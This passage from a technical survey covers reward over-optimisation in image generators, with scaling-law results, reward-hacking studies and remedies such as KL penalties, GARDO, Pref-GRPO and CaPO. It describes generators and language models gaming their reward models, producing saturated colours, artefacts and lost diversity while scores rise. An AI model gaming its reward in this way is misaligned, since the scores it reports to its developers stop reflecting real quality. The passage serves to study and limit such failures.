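For image editing, the Qwen model also grades each result from 0 to 5. The developers average the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, so probabilities of 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 3 give a score of 3.6. This avoids many of the ties that occur when the model writes a single grade, and they found that it made training smoother.

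This stage used only a few thousand prompts for image generation and about 10,000 editing examples, whereas the earlier stages used about 60 million. It ran for around 200 updates with a batch size of 256 and 16 images per prompt, and the KL penalty had a weight of only 0.001. Rewards rose quickly and mostly levelled off within about 100 updates.

The developers also trained versions on character recognition alone and on HPSv3 alone. Both developed visible faults as their scores rose, while the version trained on the mixed reward improved about as fast without them. The evidence for this is mainly example pictures. The finished model scores 0.87 on GenEval, but this is hard to interpret because GenEval is listed among the training rewards. The same paper gives a sense of how much reinforcement learning adds to a strong generator, citing published GenEval scores for Qwen-Image of 0.87 before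 it and 0.91 after.

None of these rewards measures cultural fit. If the mix scored four images of the New Year meal, each component could rate an attractive, well-lit plate of buns highly, except perhaps the one that compares the image with the prompt.

### Paying once or at every request

Fine-tuning uses less computation than best-of-n selection if the generator serves enough requests. Let C be the number of images the developer could have generated with the computation used for training. Best-of-n selection generates n − 1 extra images per request, so the two methods use the same amount of extra computation after C / (n − 1) requests.

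MammothModa2's 200 updates with a batch size of 256 require about 51,000 images if the batch size counts images, or 819,000 if it counts prompts with 16 images each. Suppose that training, including the updates, takes as much compute as generating two million images. Best-of-64 selection would use that much extra compute after about 32,000 requests, and best-of-4 after about 670,000. A popular service would pass either number quickly, but a researcher who needs 500 pictures would use less compute with selection.

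The calculation leaves out failed training runs, the search for good settings, and retraining when the reward or the generator changes. It also assumes that both uses of the reward improve the images equally, but in the 2023 comparison by Xu and colleagues, selection from 64 images clearly beat fine-tuning. Newer training methods are much stronger than the one they tested, but a fair comparison today would need human ratings of both approaches with the same reward and generator.

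A developer can also fine-tune the generator first and then select an image from a small batch. This works best if the fine-tuned generator still produces some variety for the same prompt.

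## What happens when a generator over-optimises a reward

A generator over-optimises a reward when the reward keeps rising while a held-out measure stalls or falls. The held-out measure can be a human rating or a score not used in selection or training. A developer learns very little from the rise in the reward, because selection and training are designed to produce it.

Some researchers, including Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, use "over-optimisation" only for the range in which a higher reward means lower true quality. A stall, in which the reward rises but quality does not, is still worth counting, because the developer uses more computation, and perhaps changes the generator in unwanted ways, without improving the images. The 2023 comparison of selection methods included a mild case, where nearly doubling the ImageReward score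 barely changed people's preference.

### How a score comes apart from quality

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) separates several causes of over-optimisation using an older classification of Goodhart's law, which states that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The simplest cause is noise: a reward model gives different scores to equally good images. The top score in a batch therefore reflects both quality and luck, and the larger the batch, the more luck inflates that score.

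Optimisation can also produce images unlike any the reward model was trained on. If more vivid colours went with better pictures in the training set, the reward model may keep raising the score as colours become more vivid than any in that set, long after people would have stopped liking the result.

A feature that accompanies quality without causing it can mislead a reward model even on images similar to its training data. Skilled photographers may use warm light more often than careless ones, so a reward model can learn to treat warm light as a sign of a good picture. Adding warm light to a badly composed image then raises its score without improving the composition. Gao and colleagues give a similar example for text, where informative answers tend to be longer and a reward model may learn to favour longer answers.

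Wang and colleagues put more weight on what a reward leaves out. A reward model reduces many qualities to one number, so very different outputs can get the same score, and an optimiser will move towards whichever is easiest to produce. McAllister and colleagues saw something similar when they used multimodal language models as rewards. When the model gave one overall assessment of several aims, the easiest to quantify tended to dominate, and training largely neglected the vaguer ones. Making a room look like a Brazilian home is a similarly vague aim.

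### Why the shape of the error matters

Write the reward as a sum:

score = quality + error

If quality and error are independent and both normally distributed, the expected quality of an image with a given score is

average quality + (score − average score) × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of quality and E is the variance of the error. Suppose the error has three times the variance of quality. The fraction is then 1/4, so each extra point of quality costs four points of score. This is the same case as the correlation of 0.5 in the earlier best-of-n figures. Three quarters of the increase in score is wasted, but expected quality never goes down. Gao and colleagues conclude that when quality does fall as the score rises, normally distributed noise cannot be the only cause.

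The outcome changes if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose a reward is exactly right on 99% of images, but a fault in the reward model adds a bonus to the other 1%, which are no better or worse than the rest. The bonuses vary wildly in size and are so large that the image with the biggest one is always selected. The table gives the expected quality of the selected image, in standard deviations above an ordinary one.

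| n | Normal error, correlation 0.5 | Exact, but with a huge bonus on 1% of images |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 64 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 256 | 1.4 | 0.2 |

With 256 images, there is a 92% chance that at least one gets the bonus, and the selection is then no better than a random draw. Yet the second reward does far better on the standard test, ordering about 99% of random pairs correctly, compared with 67% for the first. An error that affects one image in a hundred barely changes pairwise accuracy, but selecting the top-scoring image from a large set is likely to pick an affected one.

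*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a general result for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. If the reward's error is heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high reward while their true quality stays close to that of the reference model. The theorem therefore predicts that over-optimisation returns quality to its starting level rather than pushing it lower. If the error is light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy under the penalty can improve on the reference model by an arbitrarily large amount.

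The selected image will be worse than an ordinary one only if the error goes along with bad quality. This is plausible for images. For example, if a garish colour or a repeated texture raises the score, the winning image scores highly because of its fault. A score with a fixed range, such as VQAScore's 0 to 1, cannot have a heavy tail in the strict mathematical sense. It can still behave as in the second column over the range of n that people use, provided the errors are large compared with the ordinary spread of scores.

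### The curves for language models

Measuring over-optimisation directly would take an enormous number of human ratings, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of texts, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against a small reward model and tracked the gold model's scores for the language model's outputs.

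They describe the results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gold score, counted from zero at the start, follows

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b are fitted separately for each method and reward model. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning fails very close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite.

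With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats. The divergence for best-of-n selection is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak corresponds to about 147 samples.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 1.78 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
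| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

With these values, a developer who stops at 64 samples gets almost the whole benefit, and one who goes too far, to 1,000, loses only a twentieth of it. The gold score would return to zero at 16 nats, which takes about 24 million samples, so best-of-n selection over-optimises slowly, at least when the curve has this shape.

According to Gao and colleagues, noise lowers the constant a below what the growth in the reward would suggest, and b mostly reflects texts unlike the reward model's training data. Larger reward models had a smaller b, so their curves bent down later. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made little difference to where the gold score peaked. A KL penalty didn't raise the curve in their experiments; it had the same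 effect as stopping early.

The same pattern appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning curve to language models trained directly on preference pairs, the approach that Diffusion-DPO borrows. The paper measures quality by win rates judged by GPT-4, since there is no separate reward to plot. Models with less capacity or a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length.

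Aouad and colleagues add the amount of preference data, M. In their theory and their experiments, also on language models, the attainable gain grows roughly as

√(the smaller of ln M and the KL divergence)

Divergence beyond about ln M is therefore useless or harmful, and ten times as much data extends the useful range by only 2.3 nats. HPDv3 has about 1.17 million comparisons and the ImageReward dataset has 137,000. If the rule held for images, and the comparisons carried over to every prompt, HPDv3 would support a gain only about 9% higher. Label quality and the choice of annotators could easily matter more.

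No published work appears to fit these curves to a text-to-image generator. This is difficult for fine-tuning partly because researchers can compute only an upper bound on the KL divergence, as *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) points out. Best-of-n selection doesn't have this problem. Researchers could use HPSv3 as the gold model, train small reward models on its choices and plot the result against n.

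Even that experiment would miss one kind of failure because, as Gao and colleagues note, a gold model cannot capture the gap between what annotators choose and what people want. If annotators can't tell one dish from another, a gold model trained on their labels can't either, and the measured curve would show no over-optimisation even while the generator produced images of the wrong dish.

### What four rewards did to one generator

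The fullest study of over-optimisation in image generators so far appeared in January 2026. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned Janus-Pro, an autoregressive generator, in versions with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They trained separate copies with each of these rewards for about 3,000 steps:

- HPSv2, a general preference reward.
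- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks whether the things in the prompt are present.
- ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge whether the image matches the prompt.
- HPSv2 and Grounding DINO together.

Of the eight scores tracked during training, each generator improved mainly on its own reward and closely related ones. Training with HPSv2 raised HPSv2 and the aesthetic reward but lowered the scores for correct objects and matching meaning. Training with the detector or ORM raised these alignment scores but lowered HPSv2, the aesthetic reward and a separate measure of image quality. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward showed no consistent rise for any of the four generators. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains.

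HPSv2 led to images with vibrant backgrounds and over-saturated colours, even when the detector was part of the reward. The detector and ORM led to plain scenes with the object in the middle, which are easy to check but rather dull. Structural faults appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body that merged into a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues then tested whether reward models give lower scores to images with such faults. They assembled 202 pairs, each with one clean image and one that people had labelled as faulty. With ties counted as half right, ImageReward favoured the clean image 68% of the time, UnifiedReward 65%, HPSv2 53% and the aesthetic predictor 42%. The detector gave both images the same score in 143 pairs, and ORM did so in 149. These ties are the clearest example of a reward leaving something out. A detector still counts a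 bent racket as a racket, so training on its score does not push the generator to straighten it.

Their remedy, ArtifactReward, is a small addition to the existing reward. Its score is the probability that a 7-billion-parameter multimodal language model answers "no" when asked whether the image contains unrealistic faults. Instead of retraining the model, they used a program that repeatedly rewrote the question, using about 200 labelled images, until the answers separated clean images from faulty ones. The final wording lists things to look for, such as odd lighting and blending errors, and instructs the model to ignore deliberate artistic styles. ArtifactReward got 80% of the pairs right, though the paper doesn't make clear whether those pairs were separate from the images used to tune the question.

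The table shows scores from WISE, a benchmark in which GPT-4o grades the images. Many of its prompts depend on unstated knowledge. For example, a prompt for the traditional food of the Mid-Autumn Festival should produce an image of mooncakes. Consistency measures whether the image shows what the prompt calls for.

| Training reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B |
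|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.434 | 0.547 |
| HPSv2 | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.416 | 0.475 |
| Grounding DINO | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.445 | 0.517 |
| ORM | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.442 | 0.580 |
| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO | 0.319 | 0.481 | 0.478 | 0.570 |
| HPSv2 + ArtifactReward | 0.300 | 0.576 | 0.426 | 0.661 |
| Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.315 | 0.555 | 0.447 | 0.630 |
| ORM + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.560 | 0.467 | 0.636 |
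| HPSv2 + Grounding DINO + ArtifactReward | 0.334 | 0.577 | 0.478 | 0.647 |

These results are more encouraging than the training curves. Every reward improved the small generator on both measures, so a reward with obvious biases can still help a weak generator. But training the large generator with HPSv2 alone lowered consistency and realism while raising its aesthetic grade from 0.553 to 0.653, which is over-optimisation by the definition above. The drop in consistency is small, but it suggests that a general preference reward may not also teach a generator what people leave unsaid.

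Adding ArtifactReward raised realism in every case, usually by a wide margin, but often lowered the aesthetic grade because the colours became less intense. Even with ArtifactReward, the large generator trained with HPSv2 still had lower consistency than the untrained version. On a second benchmark, adding ArtifactReward to the combined reward barely changed the large generator's total score.

The main weakness of the study is that people labelled the 202 pairs, but only automatic scorers judged the trained generators. One automatic scorer may miss the same flaws as another. Human ratings can also agree with a rising reward. In a blind comparison on held-out prompts, *Z-Reward* (2026) found that people preferred images from the optimised generator, although the reward's own developers ran the test.

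### Lost diversity

An over-optimised generator can also produce images that are too alike, a failure that cannot be seen in any single image. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) calls this diversity collapse and distinguishes it from semantic collapse, in which the content of an image becomes unrecognisable. To measure diversity, researchers generate several images and average the distance between all pairs. They usually measure the distance with LPIPS or DreamSim, networks that estimate how different two pictures look to people.

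The loss can happen quickly. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) follows a fine-tuning run on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, using ImageReward as a held-out score.

| Measure | Before training | After 30 steps | Later in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward, GenEval prompts | 0.84 | 1.12 | 1.19 to 1.23 |
| DreamSim diversity, GenEval prompts | 0.302 | 0.179 | 0.155 to 0.168 |
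| ImageReward, DrawBench prompts | 0.86 | 1.03 | 0.98 to 1.09 |
| DreamSim diversity, DrawBench prompts | 0.274 | 0.186 | 0.174 to 0.201 |

Most of the drop in diversity happened in the first 30 steps, while the held-out reward was improving. ImageReward scores each image separately, so it does not measure how similar the images for a prompt are to each other. A developer who checked only held-out rewards would have called this run a success. Testing for over-optimisation therefore also requires at least one measure computed over the whole set of images.

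The objective encourages the generator to produce similar images for the same prompt, because the reward is no higher when good images differ. For a prompt about a family meal, the generator could produce the same table in the same room every time.

How much diversity a generator loses depends on the training method as well as the reward. Yan and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with six earlier methods, each until the aesthetic score rose from 5.51 to about 6.0. The original generator had an LPIPS diversity of 0.646. The six trained generators ranged from 0.517 to 0.647, so one lost a fifth of its diversity and another lost none. Their average ImageReward scores ranged from 0.676 to 0.965, compared with 0.916 before training. DPOK, which penalises KL divergence, kept a diversity of 0.643, while DDPO, which doesn't, fell to 0.601. But DPOK had the lower ImageReward score of the two.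 Yan and colleagues ran this comparison to show the advantage of their own method, which had a diversity of 0.653 and an ImageReward score of 0.998.

Selection also narrows the results, although it doesn't change the generator. Half of the images that best-of-64 returns are in the top 1.1% of the generator's possible outputs for a prompt, as ranked by the reward. If the reward scores one look higher than others, most users will see that look.

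### Flash-BoN and a score that stops moving

In July 2026, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Flash-BoN*, found a cheaper way to run best-of-n selection, and in testing it they came across a reward that seemed to stop working almost at once. Their method generates many rough drafts, chooses one and finishes only that one at full quality. Three shortcuts make the drafts cheap:

- The program stops a little before the last denoising step.
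- It skips a few layers of the network.
- At most steps, it predicts the network's internal values from those at earlier steps instead of computing them.

The right mixture differs between generators. Finding the fastest settings whose drafts still resemble the finished images takes a search of about three hours per generator, using 120 prompts. Random settings produced drafts so poor that selecting among them gave worse results than ordinary best-of-n.

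When a multimodal language model rated the drafts from 0 to 10, two or more drafts tied for the top score on over 80% of prompts, and at least 20 tied on roughly 30%. Flash-BoN therefore uses these ratings only to discard the weaker half of the drafts. It then compares the remaining drafts in pairs and ranks them with Elo ratings, as in chess.

Rawal and colleagues gave every method up to 300 seconds per prompt, including scoring time. Plain best-of-n beat three guided searches on all three generators and all three benchmarks, which agrees with the earlier findings on FLUX.1-dev. Flash-BoN did better still. On GenAI-Bench, its average score over the whole time budget was 0.68 on FLUX.1-dev, compared with 0.60 for best-of-n, and it matched best-of-n's final score 1.88 times as fast.

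Rawal and colleagues then varied the reward used to select images. With ImageReward, the average ImageReward score rose from 0.331 to about 1.22 within the first batch of eight candidates and stayed flat for the rest of the 300 seconds. Images selected with HPSv3 and VQAScore levelled off at ImageReward scores of about 0.65 and 0.59. Rawal and colleagues suspect over-optimisation, in which ImageReward quickly finds a narrow kind of picture that it scores highly and then gives almost identical scores to everything after that. They show one example, for a prompt describing a plate with two apples and no banana. The image selected with ImageReward included a banana, but had the highest ImageReward score of all the selected images.

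This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Rawal and colleagues describe the jump as a 270% improvement, against 40% for HPSv3 and 26% for VQAScore when each scored the images it had selected, but the percentage means little because ImageReward's zero point is arbitrary. The flat line from 8 candidates to 64 is more interesting, because the score should have risen by about another 0.6 if the scores were normally distributed. Riise and colleagues found steady growth in ImageReward scores up to 500 images with a different generator, so the ceiling isn't a fixed property of the reward model. A flat score means that the extra candidates were wasted, but it isn't over-optimisation by itself, since that requires the reward to keep rising. The banana suggests that some of the early gain was wasted too.

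Selecting with a general multimodal language model improved every evaluation score by 6% to 14%, although it never gave the best result on a score that had a matching reward. Modest gains on several independent measures are better evidence of improvement than a large gain on the measure used for selection.

### How selection and training fail

Best-of-n selection doesn't change the generator, so even its worst result is a picture the generator would occasionally have produced anyway. A bad pick affects only one request, and a developer can still look at the rejected candidates.

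Guided searches lose some of this protection. Rawal and colleagues found that a search which repeatedly copied its best half-finished images ended with candidates that looked identical. Choosing by reward can't remove an early mistake that every candidate shares. Across methods and generators, more varied candidates tended to have better final scores (correlation 0.75). Some of that correlation may reflect the number of candidates, since faster methods produced more.

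Training can go further, because each update builds on the earlier ones. When McAllister and colleagues trained for much too long, colours became steadily more saturated, grid-like noise appeared and then faded, and the style changed at random. Eventually PickScore, the reward they were training on, also began to fall. When Hong and colleagues trained with HPSv2, scores started to collapse after about 1,200 steps. At that point training has broken down, and the generator is no longer exploiting the reward. Over-optimisation begins before the reward falls, so a developer who waits for that fall will stop too late.

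Training isn't always the worse choice, however. In Gao and colleagues' language-model experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, so equal KL divergence doesn't mean equal optimisation. When they compared the methods at equal reward, the two looked similar. Reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between reward and gold score but reached a higher peak gold score.

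The failure in selection is also easier to undo, because the developer only has to replace the faulty reward. That may not repair a trained generator. Suppose a flawed reward has reduced the share of a generator's New Year images that show dumplings from 20% to almost none. Methods that compare the generator's own images would then have almost no dumplings to reward, however well the new reward model recognises them. The developer would have to restart training from the reference model.

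## Ways to limit over-optimisation

A generator is hard to repair after training, so most remedies are applied during training. Some limit how far the generator moves from its starting point, some change how reward scores are used to update it, and others improve the reward model itself. A few also apply to search at generation time, which involves no training.

### Stopping earlier and staying closer

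The simplest remedy is to train less. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, fine-tuned a generator on CLIP similarity alone and tracked three other scores. ICT measures how much of the prompt's text the image contains, HPS predicts people's choices, and HP scores the image without using the prompt.

| Change since the start | 200 steps | 300 steps | 400 steps |
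|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity (trained) | +3.40% | +6.56% | +7.27% |
| ICT | +0.26% | +4.45% | +6.16% |
| HPS | −0.08% | −2.58% | −2.78% |
| HP | −0.05% | −1.00% | −4.38% |

Stopping at step 200 would avoid almost all the drop in HPS and HP, but it would give up about half the gain in CLIP similarity and nearly all the gain in ICT. The trained score can't be used to decide where to stop, because it rises throughout.

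Developers need to use a held-out measure to decide when to stop training, but they don't always do so. In *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) generated test images after every 1,000 updates and kept the version with the best win rate over the original generator, as judged by the same rewards used in training. This method catches a run that has broken down, but not one in which the reward rises while the images get worse.

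A KL penalty lets training continue but penalises departures from the reference model. This also limits gains on the trained reward, and *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest recent figures. It trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GRPO on two rewards that a program can check, the accuracy of text drawn in the image and GenEval. With a penalty of β = 0.01, text accuracy was 0.86 after 600 updates, compared with 0.92 without the penalty, and GenEval was 0.81 after 2,000 updates, compared with 0.94. However, the penalised generators scored slightly higher than the reference model on HPSv3, PickScore and CLIPScore, while the unpenalised ones scored much lower than it on HPSv3.

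In the language-model experiments of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did no better than stopping early. A second experiment in *GARDO*, which used DiffusionNFT instead of GRPO, suggests that a penalty slows over-optimisation but doesn't prevent it, so a penalised run still needs a stopping point. After 400 updates with β = 0.04, the generator scored 0.72 on GenEval and 11.51 on HPSv3. After 1,200 updates, GenEval had risen to 0.90, but HPSv3 had dropped to 10.04 and PickScore had fallen below the reference model's.

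### Penalising only the suspicious images

An ordinary KL penalty applies to every image, including those that earned their score honestly. GARDO, short for Gated and Adaptive Regularization with Diversity-aware Optimization, applies it to roughly one image in ten. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. The program generates 24 images for a prompt and scores them with the reward it is training on. It also scores them with two small auxiliary models, the LAION aesthetic predictor and ImageReward.
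2. For each score, it computes the share of the other images that an image beats. It subtracts the average share on the two auxiliary scores from the share on the trained reward. An image that beats 90% of the others on spelling, but only 30% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward, gets 0.90 − 0.25 = 0.65.
3. The KL penalty applies only to the images with the largest differences. The proportion starts at 10% and rises or falls by a tenth when the average difference leaves its recent range.
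4. The program computes advantages as usual, then multiplies each positive one by the image's distance from its nearest neighbour in the group. The distance comes from the embeddings of an image network called DINOv3.
5. When the divergence from the reference model passes a small threshold, or after 100 updates at most, the current generator becomes the new reference model.

Step 4 would turn an advantage of 1.67 into 0.33 at a distance of 0.2, and into 0.03 for a near-copy at a distance of 0.02. Any distance below 1 shrinks a positive advantage, and diverse images lose less of it, although He et al. describe this as amplifying diverse images. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image gains nothing from being strange.

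Because step 5 resets the reference model, the penalty limits how fast the generator changes, but not how far it ends up from the original. Over 2,000 updates the reference model changes at least about 20 times, and each time the distance already travelled stops counting towards the penalty.

The table shows the generators trained on GenEval. The last four columns come from DrawBench prompts, with four images for each.

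| Training | GenEval (trained) | PickScore | HPSv3 | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.63 | 22.40 | 9.70 | 28.2 | 21.8 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.95 | 21.92 | 6.73 | 28.4 | 15.6 |
| No penalty, no division by the standard deviation | 0.94 | 22.06 | 6.91 | 28.5 | 15.9 |
| KL penalty on all images, no such division | 0.81 | 22.50 | 10.17 | 28.7 | 21.7 |
| GARDO without the diversity step | 0.95 | 22.10 | 8.61 | 28.6 | 20.0 |
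| GARDO | 0.95 | 22.34 | 9.27 | 29.4 | 25.0 |

GARDO keeps the full GenEval gain and avoids most of the loss in HPSv3. It doesn't prevent over-optimisation completely, since HPSv3 and PickScore still end slightly below the reference model. The ordinary KL penalty does better on both, so a developer who cares more about general quality than about GenEval might prefer it. GARDO looks stronger with DiffusionNFT, where it reached 0.95 on GenEval and 12.17 on HPSv3 in 400 updates. Both scores were better than the ordinary penalty's, but diversity was still a third below the reference model's.

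No human raters judged these generators, and some of the automatic measures are not fully independent of the training. He and colleagues also report the aesthetic score and ImageReward as unseen measures, but scores from those two models determine which images get the penalty. The diversity measure uses the same DINOv3 embeddings as the diversity step. PickScore, HPSv3 and CLIPScore are better evidence, because they play no part in training and share no preference data with the object-detector reward. A further test on FLUX.1-dev used HPSv2 as the trained reward and took its prompts from HPDv3, the dataset behind HPSv3, so a gain on HPSv3 would be weaker evidence there.

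A strong penalty towards a fixed reference model can block useful changes as well as harmful ones. In one test, the original generator drew exactly ten objects correctly 1% of the time. After training on prompts for one to nine objects, it did so 9% of the time with an ordinary penalty (β = 0.04), 28% with no penalty and 38% with GARDO. Similarly, if the reference model rarely shows dumplings at a New Year meal, a strong penalty would discourage the generator from adding them.

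### Comparing images instead of scoring them

GRPO turns almost equal scores into full-size updates because it divides score differences by the group's standard deviation. In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an "illusory advantage" and consider it a root cause of over-optimisation. In their experiments, training on UnifiedReward led to unnaturally dark images, and training on HPSv2 led to over-saturated ones.

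Pref-GRPO replaces the scores with comparisons. A multimodal language model compares every pair of images in a group, and each image's reward is the share of its comparisons it wins. GRPO then normalises these win rates as usual.

This doesn't weaken the updates from groups of nearly identical images. If the judge ranks four images consistently, their win rates are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0, and their advantages are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The advantages are the same whether the winner is the only image with dumplings or just has slightly warmer light.

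Win rates limit the influence of a single extreme score. In a group of 24 where one image gets an extremely high score and the rest are equal, that image's advantage is 4.8. With win rates from a consistent ranking, the top image's advantage is never more than 1.7. This protects against a reward model's occasional large errors. A judge that sees both images may also be more reliable on close pairs than one that scores each separately, which is Wang and colleagues' main argument.

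*GARDO* tests the illusory-advantage explanation by having GRPO subtract the average but skip the division. This raised HPSv3 only from 6.73 to 6.91, compared with 9.70 for the reference model (see the table above). The rise for text accuracy was similar, from 8.11 to 8.32. Magnified differences therefore explain little of the damage in those runs. They may matter more with learned rewards, whose scores for similar images are probably closer together than the results of an object check.

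Comparing every pair of images also takes a lot of computation, since a group of 24 images contains 276 pairs. Wang and colleagues report an improvement of 5.84% on UniGenBench, their own benchmark of 600 prompts, with gains of about 12% on text rendering and logical reasoning. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, graded how well the images matched the prompts, so these figures are weak evidence about whether people find the pictures less dark or less saturated.

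### When several rewards are better than one

Averaging several reward models can limit over-optimisation, but it reduces only the errors that the models don't share. Suppose an image with dumplings is worth 6 points and a warmly lit plate of buns is worth 4. Three reward models all score the dumplings correctly. The first overrates the warm light and gives the buns 7, while the other two give them 4. The average for the buns is 5, so the dumplings win. If all three overrate warm light in the same way, the average is 7 and the buns win, and adding more models with the same weakness doesn't change the result.

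For K rewards whose errors have the same variance E and a correlation of c with each other, the variance of the average error is

E × [1/K + (1 − 1/K) × c]

In the earlier case, the error has three times the variance of quality, so a single reward has a correlation of 0.5 with quality. If everything is normally distributed, the average of four such rewards would perform as follows.

| Correlation between the errors | Correlation of the average with quality | Gain in quality, best of 64 |
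|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 1.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.53 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.2 |

With errors correlated at 0.8, four rewards are barely better than one, and an unlimited number would reach a correlation of only 0.54. Real reward models can share errors for many reasons. PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore and the aesthetic predictor all build on CLIP, and none of their annotators had to know what food belongs on a particular table. GARDO's test for suspicious images has the same limit. If the auxiliary rewards overrate the same images as the trained reward, their scores don't diverge from its scores, so GARDO applies no penalty.

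Rewards with different purposes are more likely to have different errors, but they also favour different images. He and colleagues trained without a KL penalty on a mix of 80% text accuracy, 10% aesthetic score and 10% ImageReward. Text accuracy rose much more slowly than under GARDO, which uses the aesthetic and ImageReward models only to decide where the KL penalty applies.

### Calibrated rewards and Pareto pairs

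Rewards need a common scale before they are added up, or the one with the widest range dominates. Lee and colleagues address this with Calibrated Preference Optimization (CaPO). They generated 16 images with the reference model for each of 100,000 prompts. An image's calibrated reward is the average probability that it beats the other 15, with each probability computed from the gap between the two images' scores using the Bradley-Terry formula. This reward is always between 0 and 1, so no reward can dominate through its scale, and an extremely high score counts as no more than a certain win. However, calibration keeps each reward model's ranking of the images, including any mistakes in it.

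CaPO then chooses pairs of images to train on. One image dominates another if it scores at least as high on every reward and higher on at least one. The upper Pareto frontier consists of the images that no other image dominates, and the lower one of those that dominate no other. Suppose three images have these scores for looks and for matching the prompt:

| Image | Looks | Match | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
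| A | 0.95 | 0.40 | 1.35 |
| B | 0.50 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.70 | 1.10 |

Choosing by the sum would make A the preferred image, although it matches the prompt badly. A is on the upper frontier because no other image dominates it, and also on the lower frontier because it dominates no other image. CaPO removes images that are on both frontiers from the preferred set, leaving B as the preferred image and C available as a rejected one.

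Another way to limit over-optimisation is to give the training loss a finite target. Diffusion-DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the generator's implied rewards for the preferred and rejected images. CaPO averages each image's calibrated rewards and trains the implied rewards to differ by as much as the two averages do. If the averages are 0.9 and 0.3, the target gap is 0.6, and widening the gap beyond that increases the loss.

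Lee and colleagues trained SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, on rewards for overall preference (MPS), alignment (VQAScore) and aesthetics (VILA). When they trained it on VILA alone, its images beat the original's 83.1% of the time on VILA but only 49.6% on VQAScore. Training on all three rewards with frontier pairs gave win rates of 61.2% on MPS, 54.6% on VQAScore and 79.2% on VILA. Pairs chosen by the sum of calibrated rewards did equally well on MPS but worse on VQAScore (52.5%) and VILA (75.0%). None of these three-reward results is on a held-out score, because the generator trained on all three. Some of the prompts used to choose the final version of SDXL also came from the collection used to test it.

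People saw far less improvement. For each comparison, five paid raters judged pairs of images for 200 prompts and were told to pick the better-looking image in each pair.

| Comparison | Share preferring CaPO |
|---|---|
| SDXL with CaPO against SDXL | 54.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium with CaPO against the original | 53.5% |
| SDXL with CaPO against SDXL with Diffusion-DPO | 52.0% |

With 1,000 votes per comparison, the statistical error is at least 1.6 percentage points, so the last result could be chance. CaPO had a 79% win rate on an aesthetic reward, but a 54.5% win rate among people asked about looks. It may well prevent the worst damage from over-optimisation, but the raters did not notice most of its gain in aesthetic score.

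An automatic comparison between CaPO and Diffusion-DPO has a different weakness, because Lee and colleagues used PickScore both to train CaPO for this test and to evaluate it. CaPO won on PickScore by 22.83 to 22.71, but PickScore was trained on Pick-a-Pic, the same choices that Diffusion-DPO trains on directly, so this result can't show whether either generator has avoided that dataset's biases. CaPO's leads on MPS (11.71 to 11.59) and VQAScore (0.838 to 0.834) are more informative.

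### A separate target for every prompt

A plain bowl of rice probably can't reach the same aesthetic score as a mountain sunset without becoming a different picture. Ba and colleagues argue that over-optimisation comes from ignoring such differences between prompts. Many methods minimise a constant minus the reward, with the same constant for every prompt, so they keep trying to raise the reward for prompts that have already reached their limit.

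The problem with such a loss is that it has no point at which an image counts as good enough. Setting a separate target for each prompt provides one. The constant is harmless, since changing it doesn't alter the gradient.

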